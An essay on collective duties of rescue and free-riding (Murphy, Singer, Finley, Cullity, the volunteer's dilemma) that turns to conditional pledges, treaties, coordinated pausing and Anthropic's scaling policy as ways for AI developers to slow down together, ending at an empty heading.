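The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that the duty to help people belongs collectively to everyone who can help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, contrast this with the duty not to harm, which each person has separately. On Murphy's view, each person on the shore owes a fair share of the whole rescue. If there are ten rescuers and ten swimmers, each rescuer owes one rescue, even after the others leave. Murphy objects to utilitarianism because it requires too much of people who do their part when many others don't, not because it requires a lot.

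The political philosopher David Miller reaches a similar position by thinking about responsibility. In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) asks what justice demands when a group could avert some harm and each member knows their share, but some shirk. He has fishing quotas and emissions targets in mind as well as rescues. He argues elsewhere that people who walk away are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the path to the water. The rescues they failed to make are still their responsibility, so it would be wrong to pass the burden to those who stayed.

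It isn't entirely clear that either Murphy or Miller would let a rescuer stop after one rescue. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, takes Murphy to deny that anyone must save a second child when another passer-by refuses to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think Murphy may exempt some special emergencies, but not recurring ones. They also report that Miller accepts a humanitarian duty to step in and denies only that it is a duty of justice. Miller and his critics may therefore agree that the rescuer should go back, but disagree about whether the swimmer has a claim of justice to be rescued.

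### The swimmers still in the water

Peter Singer and Peter Unger think people have stringent duties to do more when others do less. Singer argued in 1971 that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however many others could do it instead. He was writing about the nine million refugees from East Bengal. Their upkeep would cost an estimated £464 million a year, and they had so far received about £65 million.

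Giving What We Can's reprint, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, includes his reply to the fair-share argument. The argument is that if everyone in my position gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, and since I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my position, I need give only £5. Singer points out that the premise is conditional but the conclusion is not. All that follows is that I would owe only £5 if everyone else gave £5. Similarly, each person on the shore would owe only one rescue if all ten went in, but five have left.

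Singer's view seems to risk waste, because if everyone gives a lot expecting others to give little, the refugees will get more money than they can use. He answers that this can happen only when people give at about the same time without knowing what others are doing. The five on the shore can see who has left and how many swimmers remain, so they won't make more rescues than necessary.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska use the fallen tree against Miller. If a tree had kept five rescuers from the water, hardly anyone would doubt that the other five should each try to save two people. Miller is right that walking away is blameworthy and being stuck behind a tree isn't, but we don't normally refuse to help people because somebody else has wronged them. Five patients who have rabies because an enemy set a sick dog on them should have the same chance of treatment as five who happened to meet one. The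 blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues that if rescuers shouldn't suffer for other people's failings, neither should the people who need rescuing, who have much more to lose.

It is also hard to say when to work out the shares. People might arrive on the shore twenty seconds apart, and Murphy needs some reason to count them at one moment and ignore later changes. Suppose one of the ten then easily rescues all ten swimmers. If the shares are fixed, the other nine still owe a rescue each, with nobody left to save. The obvious answer is that their duties have lapsed, but then what each person owes does depend on what others have done. It isn't obvious why a share can shrink when someone does more but can't grow when someone does less.

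Murphy could reply that fairness protects people from extra burdens, and nobody needs protection from having less to do. But this reply assumes that fairness among the rescuers should limit what they owe the swimmers, which his critics deny.

### How much the unfairness matters

Horton and Murphy both find it objectionable to require a second rescue, but they disagree about why. Murphy says the requirement isn't unfair in the standard sense, because a principle like Singer's treats everyone alike and requires the people who left to do more too. Horton imagines a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month's extra work in return for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands another month's work. The warden couldn't defend this by saying that he treats every prisoner the same way, because he would be treating all of them unfairly.

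Horton thinks requiring a second rescue is unfair because everyone who *should* contribute ought to share the burden, not only those who do. But unfairness varies in degree, and other considerations can outweigh it. If a second rescue saves a life and only leaves the rescuer with a wet coat, the unfairness hardly matters. If it would require a great sacrifice, the unfairness is greater and might excuse him. Horton can therefore say that the five owe a second rescue while accepting that unfairness sometimes counts.

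### Burden dumping

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, also thinks it is unfair that the five have to do more, but he blames the people who left, not the principle that requires the others to stay. He calls what they did *burden dumping*, which wrongs both the swimmers they should have saved and the rescuers who have to do their work. The swimmers can complain even if somebody else saves them.

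On Finley's account, each person must make as many rescues as she can, given

- her abilities
- how much help people need
- how much cost she can reasonably be required to bear
- how much of the work others can be expected to do.

Finley argues that leavers aren't excused by knowing that conscientious people will do everything, though the last item seems to excuse them. "Expected" has two meanings. We expect each leaver to make one rescue in the sense that he ought to, and none in the sense that we can predict it. The prediction gives those who stay more to do, but it doesn't reduce what he owes.

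Each person who fails in their duty therefore adds to the total blame without reducing anyone else's. If the five who stay do all they can and three swimmers still drown, only the leavers have wronged those three. If one of the five goes home after a single easy rescue, he wrongs them too, and the leavers are no less guilty. Finley says the wrongdoing in one emergency has no upper limit, as long as enough people have a duty to help.

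A leaver has a cleverer excuse if the rescuers are already doing all they can. Suppose eight people leave instead of five, and nobody can manage more than two rescues. The two who stay save four swimmers between them. Each of the eight can admit that he let people drown but deny that he gave the rescuers more work, because they would still have made two trips each if he alone had helped. Each is right about the facts, since at least four of the eight would have to come back before anyone who stayed could do less.

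Finley discusses a smaller version of this case and borrows an idea about voting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Each vote for the winning candidate counts as a force towards her victory, even if she would have won without it. Likewise, each absence counts as a force towards the extra burden. But this isn't enough for blame, since a voter might mark the wrong box because of a muscle spasm, so Finley adds a condition from David Brink and Dana Nelkin that people are to blame only if they had a fair opportunity to do better. They must be able to see what is right and act on it, and their circumstances mustn't prevent them.

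The leaver can reply that he had no opportunity to lighten anyone's load. Finley answers with a case of poisoning. Smith and Jones each have one ingredient of an antidote, which works only if the victim gets both. If Jones offers hers and begs Smith to offer his, but he refuses, only Smith is responsible for the death. If both refuse, both are responsible, though neither could have prevented it alone. Their responsibility depends on whether they were willing, much as it did for Caligula's guards. On the shore, being willing means going into the water, which each of the eight could have done whatever the others did.

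Finley concludes that someone dumps a burden if his culpable failure, together with similar failures by others, is enough to give the rescuers more than their fair share. This view has stranger results when people can choose whom to help. In October 2013 more than 300 migrants died when a boat sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa. Italy then ran a naval rescue programme credited with saving some 200,000 people in about a year, and asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Finley imagines France doing nothing while Italy rescues people at sea and Bulgaria rescues others at its land border. Italy can complain about France. But if France responds by helping Bulgaria, Italy no longer has a complaint, although it has as much work as before. Finley accepts this because France is now doing its share of all the rescuing that needs doing. Finley's view also means that Italy has a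 complaint against almost everyone who does too little anywhere, which makes the complaint hard to press against anyone in particular.

Finley doesn't try to settle how much more people must do when others do nothing. He rejects Horton's view that unfairness can reduce the amount, and is inclined to side with Anja Karnein, who thinks it affects only what those who left owe the rescuers. Suppose a second rescue would probably break the rescuer's arm, and that she would only just be required to accept this if a tree had blocked the others. Horton's view might excuse her because the others walked away instead, but Karnein's wouldn't. Karnein's view seems better because the swimmer had no part in the unfairness and would die because of it.

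The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a duty to take up slack encourages people to leave work for those with "tenderer consciences". Finley replies that people who do this still act wrongly, so they cannot escape blame this way. He admits that he has no answer if the worry is only about how people will behave. Rescuers who were known to stop after saving one person might prompt more people to help next time, but they would have to let five swimmers drown today to gain that reputation.

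### When free-riding is wrong, and whom it wrongs

The people who left have dumped a burden on the others, but that alone doesn't make them free-riders, because they may have gained nothing from the rescue. *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity, 1995) begins with someone who rides public transport without a ticket in a town that relies on passengers' honesty. One more passenger harms nobody, but Cullity thinks she acts unfairly because she gives herself "objectionably preferential treatment". The service exists only because others are willing to pay, and she exempts herself from paying while relying on them not to do the same.

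This is a version of the *principle of fair play*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955. People who restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls limited the principle to just institutions whose benefits people have voluntarily accepted. Robert Nozick illustrated the appeal of such a limit by imagining a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment.

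Cullity thinks the limit is a mistake. In one of his cases, pollution from fishing boats is harming the catch in a lake. All the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and to help pay for cleaning it up. The last says he never asked for a cleaner lake. Cullity considers him as unfair as the fare-evader, since both depend on others' willingness to pay for something worth its price. He can't find any reason why it should matter that she boarded a bus while the fisherman just stayed where he was. On his principle, someone who benefits from a scheme acts unfairly by refusing to do what it asks of her if

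- she is better off with the scheme, including her own contribution, than without it
- treating all comparable demands as binding wouldn't leave practically everyone worse off
- she isn't refusing as a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The second condition covers cases like Nozick's gang. In Cullity's own example, elves mend a man's shoes overnight, unasked, and leave a bill. He doesn't have to pay, even if the work is good and the price is fair, because practically everyone would be worse off if we had to pay for every unsolicited service that was worth its price.

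By this test, someone who leaves and doesn't care about the swimmers isn't free-riding on the rescuers, since he gains nothing from what they do. It would be different if all twenty belonged to a swimming club whose members take turns watching from the shore and rescue one another. A member who enjoys that protection when he swims but walks off when it is his turn to watch is like the fare-evader. He wrongs both the swimmers he leaves in danger and the members who follow the rule. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, says that a passenger without a ticket violates an obligation to the other riders, and that the only fair return is to follow the same rules as they do.

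If all ten leave, none has free-ridden on the others, just as no one did in the town that never built its levee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a group might bring disaster on itself in this way without anyone having done wrong. A failed rescue is different because the victims are the swimmers, not the people who failed to act, so the swimmers have a complaint against all ten.

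### Sending the leavers a bill

If the unfairness is between the rescuers and those who left, it seems natural to settle it afterwards. Suppose a rescuer's first rescue costs her £100 in lost work and ruined clothes, and her second costs £300 because she is exhausted and needs time off to recover. If all ten people had gone in, each would have lost £100. Instead, the five who stayed each lost £400, and the five who left each saved £100.

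If each leaver pays only the £100 he saved, the rescuers are still £300 out of pocket. Each leaver has to pay £300, three times what he saved, to bring them back to their fair share. That seems right, since the extra cost arose only because the leavers did nothing. Finley mentions such compensation, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska agree that people who don't do their part may owe it to those they have harmed, but leave open whether anyone should try to collect it.

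Someone who leaves a rescue to others already had a duty to help, so he can't excuse himself by saying that he never asked them to do his share. The man whose shoes the elves mended could say that, because he owed them nothing beforehand. Someone who stayed on the shore because he couldn't swim had no duty to rescue anyone, so the rescuers shouldn't bill him.

Having a claim to the money doesn't entitle the rescuers to take it by force. Cullity thinks that if anyone should use force against the fisherman, it is the police. If everyone could enforce their own complaints of unfairness, practically everyone would be worse off. Fishermen who used force would also be claiming a privilege while relying on others to give it up, which is the same unfairness they complain about. A rescuer also can't wait on the shore until the leavers agree to pay, because her duty to the swimmers doesn't depend on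 payments among the people on land.

### When one rescuer is enough

Suppose now that only one person is drowning, and any of several onlookers could save him alone. Each onlooker must go in unless someone else is going in. This reverses the condition in the case of Caligula's guards, where the others' inaction could be an excuse.

Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Let *b* be the value that each of *N* onlookers places on the rescue and *c* the cost of making it, where *c* is less than *b*. Nobody can see what the others are doing, and each waits with the same probability, *q*. An onlooker can then expect

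- *b* − *c* from going in
- *b*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) from waiting, because the swimmer lives unless all *N* − 1 others wait too.

If waiting were the better choice, everyone would wait, and then each would do better to go in. If going in were better, everyone would go, and then each would do better to wait. The onlookers' behaviour is therefore stable only when the two are worth the same, which happens when *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *N* of them wait is *q*ᴺ, which works out as *c*/*b* to the power *N*/(*N* − 1). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2, the results are:

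| Onlookers | Chance that a given onlooker goes in | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 80% | 4% |
| **5** | 33% | 13% |
| **10** | 16% | 17% |

A bigger crowd makes help less likely, as it could when someone had to call for a human chain. But the risk that nobody goes in never rises above *c*/*b*, however large the crowd. If the onlookers cared enough about the swimmer for *c*/*b* to be 0.001, the chance that all five would wait would be less than 1 in 5,000. How much they care therefore matters much more than how many of them there are. The formula shows what would be stable among people who can't see or speak to each other, so we can infer little from it about a real beach, where people usually can.

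An onlooker who was sure that nobody else would go in would do best to go in herself, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The idea of fair shares isn't much help, because nobody can carry out a fifth of a rescue. If five people each treated a one-in-five chance of going in as their fair share, and decided separately, there would be a 33 per cent chance that none of them went in. They would do much better to draw lots, or to agree that the nearest person goes.

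A fifth kind of free-riding is possible here, in which an onlooker is ready to act but counts on someone else to go first. She would make the whole rescue alone if she had to, but she waits a little in the hope that someone else will. She isn't pretending to be willing, and she differs from the man on the towel, who wanted somebody else to organise a rescue that he would join. If another person goes in, she gets the result she wanted without having to act. If nobody does, all the onlookers can truthfully say that they would have gone had they known that the others wouldn't.

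A bystander often does nothing wrong by waiting, for example when a stronger swimmer is closer to the water and already taking off his shoes. But it is unfair if she waits only because she expects others to be less willing to wait than she is. She is then giving herself an exemption that she relies on them not to take, as Cullity's fare-evader does. The person who goes in has a complaint against her, and so does the person being rescued, who spent longer in the water because she waited.

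Onlookers are more likely to act if they agree beforehand to split the cost of any rescue equally, because going in then costs each of them only *c*/*N* more than waiting. With the same figures, the chance that nobody acts falls from 13 per cent to about 2 per cent for five onlookers, and from 17 per cent to about 1 per cent for ten. They can split the cost of a ruined coat or a lost day's wages, but if the rescuer drowns, the others can't take on a share of that loss.

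## Pledges that take effect only if enough others join

The onlookers on the shore were more likely to act if they had agreed beforehand to share the cost of a rescue. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, proposes a different kind of advance agreement for people who work at AI companies. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab promised the same. This is a *conditional pledge*, which binds its signers only once a stated number of others have signed.

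### The researchers' pledge

The post leaves N and K open and suggests counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Organisers would first ask employees in a survey whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If enough were willing, the organisers would build a secure website where researchers could sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would show the number of signers at each lab without identifying the lab, and would publish the names only if every lab reached N. Signers would then stop advancing AI capabilities, for example by taking unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

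The author expects several barriers. Signers might lose their pay or jobs, and a foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa would have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny. The organisers would also have to check where people work without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. In a LessWrong discussion called *what if ai safety employees unionised*, one commenter replied that union contracts already deal with many of these problems through strike funds, immigration clauses and rules against dismissal without just cause.

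The author thinks the project would be useful even if it failed, because researchers' reluctance to sign would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself. But that evidence would be hard to interpret, since researchers who are frightened about AI may still not sign because they are just as frightened about their visas.

The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. Nobody seems to have launched it, though employees have organised in other ways. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government in July to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but didn't promise to stop work themselves. In September, The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that some AI workers were urging executives to pause, and that some had formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*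 recommends that employees form organisations that could strike. Under US law, a company couldn't fire people for belonging to one or for striking over working conditions. It could fire people who struck over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions, but might not dare to fire the best researchers because they are so hard to replace.

### When a signature is decisive

The pledge is an *assurance contract*, in which people agree to contribute only if total contributions reach a set level. Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) gives the example of a lighthouse, which is useless until it is complete. People hold back partly because they fear wasting their money on half a lighthouse, and the contract removes that fear. In the assurance game, each developer had to be two-thirds sure that the other would slow down before doing so itself. Someone who signs an assurance contract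 doesn't need that confidence, because she doesn't have to do anything until enough others have signed.

She may still prefer to leave the signing to others. Suppose the labs have 1,000 researchers between them, and the pledge takes effect if 300 sign, whichever labs they work at. A halt is worth $50,000 to each of the 1,000, because it makes everyone safer, and costs each signer $20,000 in lost pay and damaged prospects. The table shows what one researcher gains:

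| Other people who sign | She signs | She does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **298 or fewer** | $0 | $0 |
| **Exactly 299** | $30,000 | $0 |
| **300 or more** | $30,000 | $50,000 |

Her signature changes the outcome only if exactly 299 others sign. If more do, she is $20,000 better off staying out. Signing therefore pays only if the chance that exactly 299 others sign, given that at least 299 do, is above 40 per cent (the cost divided by the benefit).

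That condition is hard to meet. If each of the other 999 has an independent 30 per cent chance of signing, the chance that exactly 299 sign is about 2.8 per cent, and the chance that 300 or more sign is about 50 per cent. Signing then brings her an expected gain of about $800 and an expected loss of about $10,000. If all 1,000 reasoned this way and chose separately, the gain and loss would balance only when each had about a 21 per cent chance of signing, and the chance of getting 300 signatures would then be far below one in a billion. Exactly 300 people could all have good reason to sign if each knew that the other 299 were signing, but somebody would have to decide which 300 people those were.

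A public count helps, because the 300th signer can see that her signature will bring the pledges into effect. But when the count reaches 299, each of the remaining 701 would gain $30,000 by signing and $50,000 if somebody else signed, so they face a volunteer's dilemma. The post also proposes letting people revoke their pledges if their circumstances change. Someone who never meant to stop work could then sign early, to encourage the others, and withdraw as the count neared 300. The organisers could prevent this by refusing withdrawals once the count was close, except from people who had left their lab.

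Signing has a small expected cost even before the pledge reaches its threshold, because names might leak. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would cost a signer $100,000, the expected cost of signing is $2,000, even if the pledge never takes effect. She would then need at least a 1 in 15 chance of being decisive to break even.

So far she has counted only her own gains. If the halt happens, the 1,000 researchers together gain $50 million and the 300 signers together lose $6 million. A 2.8 per cent chance of causing the halt is worth roughly $1.2 million to the group, while her expected loss from signing is $10,000. Even if she cared about her colleagues' money only a hundredth as much as her own, she should sign. A purely selfish researcher has a strong incentive to stay out, but very slight concern for her colleagues removes it unless she thinks the pledge has almost no chance.

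The economist Alex Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a selfish reason to sign by paying signers a bonus if too few people join. If a sponsor offered each signer $1,000, a researcher who expected the pledge to fail would have a reason to join it. Tabarrok explains in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* that, in theory, people keep signing for the bonus until the total reaches the threshold. But the bonus doesn't change the last row of the table, where she still does better by staying out. It would also attract people who wanted the $1,000 but didn't intend to stop work. The sponsor couldn't hold them to the pledge by collecting contributions in advance, as someone raising money for a lighthouse can, because each contribution is three months of not working.

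### A threshold for each lab

The LessWrong pledge requires N signatures from every lab, which lets the staff of any one lab veto it. Suppose the 1,000 researchers work at four labs with 400, 300, 200 and 100 staff, and the pledge needs 75 signatures from each. The total is still 300, but 26 people at the smallest lab can stop the pledge by refusing, even if all 900 people at the other labs sign. At the largest lab, it would take 326. An executive who wanted to prevent a halt would only have to pressure a few people at the smallest lab.

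Signatures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across companies. When *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers in late July 2026, 533 worked at Anthropic and 62 at Meta. If they had been signing the researchers' pledge with N set at 100, it would not have taken effect, because too few people at Meta had signed.

The rule is reasonable, however, because a lab whose staff kept working could use the halt to catch up. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated that the labs they trusted less were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long halt would need the help of people at xAI. By the same estimate, a one-month halt might not. A shorter halt could therefore go ahead without the labs whose staff are least likely to sign, but it would give less time for safety research.

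### Thresholds set too high

A sixth kind of free-riding is to let others meet the threshold without joining them, or to set one's own threshold so high that others will never reach it. A researcher who wants a halt can let 300 colleagues sign and get the $50,000 benefit without the $20,000 cost. Or she can announce that she will stop work when 900 of the 1,000 agree to. If 300 others sign a pledge with the lower threshold, she benefits from their halt, keeps her salary and can still say she is willing to stop. If nobody signs, she gets no such benefit, but she can blame the 900 for not agreeing.

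Someone who pledges to act only if enough others join can set the required number so high that she will never have to act. The guard also claimed a readiness that nobody would ever test, but he had to hope the occasion didn't arise. The proposed survey would let people set such a number, because it asks what version of the pledge they would accept.

A researcher can also have an honest reason to set a high threshold. A company would find it harder to dismiss 900 people than 300, so a nervous researcher might be willing to stop work only with the larger group. If the pledge requires all 1,000 signatures, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal prevents the halt. But even if each researcher were 99.9 per cent likely to sign, independently of the rest, all 1,000 would sign only about 37 per cent of the time. A lower threshold makes room for free-riders, but it also means that a few holdouts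 can't prevent everyone else from acting.

Asking what fewer people could achieve helps to judge whether someone's threshold is honest. If 300 researchers could bring about a worthwhile halt, someone who insists on 900 should be able to explain why the other 600 are needed.

### States outside a treaty

Treaties have entry thresholds too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They think it could work only if both the United States and China joined. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries would start as the only members of the treaty's executive council, and either could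 veto its decisions.

A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is much less strict. Its draft lets a country leave six months after giving notice, without giving up its chips. A country that could keep its chips might join, learn how far its rivals had got, and then leave and race them.

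Miotti's treaty would also be easier to start, since it would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it. No country could block it by staying out. But the first two members might be small states with no frontier developers, and everyone would still be waiting for the United States and China to join.

Countries outside the treaty would benefit from its members' restraint without practising any themselves, so MIRI proposes rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members would get access to shared computing power for safe uses, and the first to join would pay for much of the early monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and might be unable to sell AI services to members. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project and, as a last resort, attack it. These measures change what a country can expect from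 staying out, as the fine did for a developer that raced alone. But Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Companies could also tie a pause to what their models can do, instead of to how many people have signed something. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose, there are five steps:

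1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safety measures in place, perhaps with outside help.
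5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett don't say exactly what should count as failing, or how similar a rival's model must be before its developer has to pause. They suggest the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for stopping, so a model that had failed would have to pass harder and more varied tests.

The scheme could take four forms. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract with one another, with penalties for breaking it. In the third, they all authorize the same auditor to test their models, announce a failure and decide when work may resume. In the fourth, the law requires all of this and a regulator enforces it. Alaga and Schuett find the auditor version particularly promising for now and think the law should eventually require pauses.

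Under this kind of condition, nobody can keep raising the number of colleagues who must sign first. But the developers have to agree on the tests, and one that wanted to avoid pausing could hold out for tests its models would always pass, or train its models to pass them. A developer might also trigger a pause dishonestly, to hold back competitors if it was leading or to catch up if it had fallen behind. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make both kinds of abuse harder to hide.

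### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

Antitrust law may forbid the versions that give developers the most assurance about one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds *per se*, meaning without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like one, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. On his analysis, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

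| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| **Pausing agreement** | The other developers | The developers together | Highest |
| **Mutual auditor** | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still present |
| **Legal requirement** | A regulator | A regulator | Mostly disappears |

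Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, although they said they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they are also evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

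The companies might argue that a pause protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and even one that won might spend years in court. According to The Irish Times, the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to slow down.

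Astral Codex Ten notes that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies, so researchers at two labs might be able to agree on something their executives could not. That would be an advantage of the researchers' pledge over a similar promise by the labs, as long as the executives weren't arranging it.

### Asking for permission

A developer can reasonably decline to sign a formal pausing agreement today because signing could lead to years in court. This doesn't justify doing nothing, since voluntary pausing carries little legal risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could also commit separately to pausing when a model fails a test, without discussing it with the others.

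Companies can also try to reduce the risk. Aas made a similar point about the German officers, whose mistrust excused them only if they couldn't have overcome it without too great a sacrifice. The officers risked execution, whereas writing to a regulator takes little more than a company's lawyers' time. Alaga and Schuett recommend consulting the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. Felstead reports that by June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and that the inquiry had received several requests to protect safety work. If developers have a collective obligation to pause together, being ready to do so plausibly includes asking for the law to allow it.

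Asking for federal guidance might not be enough, because it wouldn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. The safest solution would therefore be an act of Congress requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, but Felstead considers that the least likely option in the near term. Regulators could also have good reasons to refuse. A pause might protect the leading companies from competition, and Felstead wants any exception to be narrow enough that they can't use it as cover for ordinary collusion. A company that had asked and been refused would be excused from making the agreement, but it would still have to do what it could alone.

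Legal permission is itself a public good, because guidance that one company obtains would help all of them. Each therefore has some reason to leave the asking to another. But any company can write to a regulator without waiting for the rest. One that keeps citing antitrust law and never asks seems to be avoiding an answer that might take away its excuse.

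## Safety commitments that AI companies make conditional on their rivals

A company doesn't need its rivals' consent to announce what it would do if they slowed down, and a unilateral announcement carries little antitrust risk. Anthropic made such an announcement on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute. Most of the essay is about how much AI development is already done by AI, but near the end it discusses what a slowdown would require.

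### What Anthropic expects to do

Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its leading rivals verifiably did the same. The word "expect" makes this a forecast, so if the others stopped and Anthropic carried on, it would have made a wrong prediction but not broken a promise. The wording may just be candid, since no company knows what position it will be in, but Anthropic writes "we will" elsewhere when it means to commit itself. It also doesn't say how much it would slow down, so even a slight slowdown would fit the forecast.

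Anthropic's forecast of what it would do assumes that developers have systems for checking that others around the world have really stopped and that nobody is using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Those systems didn't exist in June 2026, and nobody can test the forecast until somebody builds them.

The rivals that matter are those "at or near the frontier", but it isn't clear who counts. Fortune (2026) presumed that Anthropic meant companies such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Those are all American, whereas Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries. Anthropic doesn't say whether every lab near the frontier must join, or how many months behind a lab can be and still count as near. With the term this loose, a company that wanted to keep going could probably always find a lab that hadn't stopped.

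Anthropic sets a high standard for verification. It distinguishes verifying that a rival has stopped from detecting that it hasn't, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that carried on while the rest paused could take the lead. These are good reasons to want strong evidence, but Anthropic doesn't describe any evidence that would be strong enough. It accepts that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but doesn't say what those rules should be.

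The commitment to preparatory work is firmer. The Institute will do research and take action to help build the verification systems. It will also hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies, and publish the results. None of this is conditional on what rivals do, so it avoids the deadlock in Aas's account, where each member has to help organise only if the others will. The promise is vague, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Anthropic hadn't been specific about what it would do. But outsiders can check whether the discussions happen and whether anyone builds the systems.

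### What a lone pause would achieve

Anthropic admits that it could also pause by itself immediately. It objects that this would change which company is in the lead without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

How strong this objection is depends on what the pause is for. If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next company and stops for a year, the next company catches up after three months and carries on, so the frontier is delayed by three months, however long Anthropic waits. If the aim is to give governments and safety researchers more time, a year's pause gives them only three months. But if the aim is to keep Anthropic's own models from causing a disaster, a lone pause could achieve most of it. Companies do sometimes stop for this reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model when it needed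 more time to meet its own safety standards.

A company that paused alone might also persuade its rivals to follow, as Ann would have followed Ben if he had stopped polluting the river first. That depends on what the rivals want. A rival in an assurance game might well pause too, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would take the lead.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to make safety commitments that did not mention its rivals' behaviour in this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) barred the company from training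 or deploying models capable of causing catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations are close where the precautions are familiar. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, whatever others do, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapons. The plans and recommendations differ more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing such a model, while its own plan includes ambitious research into how to achieve that security.

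An appendix lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic will do:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
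- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI research automation that doubles the speed of AI progress. The first two commitments don't apply below that level.

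The two commitments also don't require Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and can't say that all its competitors have contained the risk. Competitive pressure would be strongest in this situation. Anthropic clarified in April that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

### When a rival is less careful

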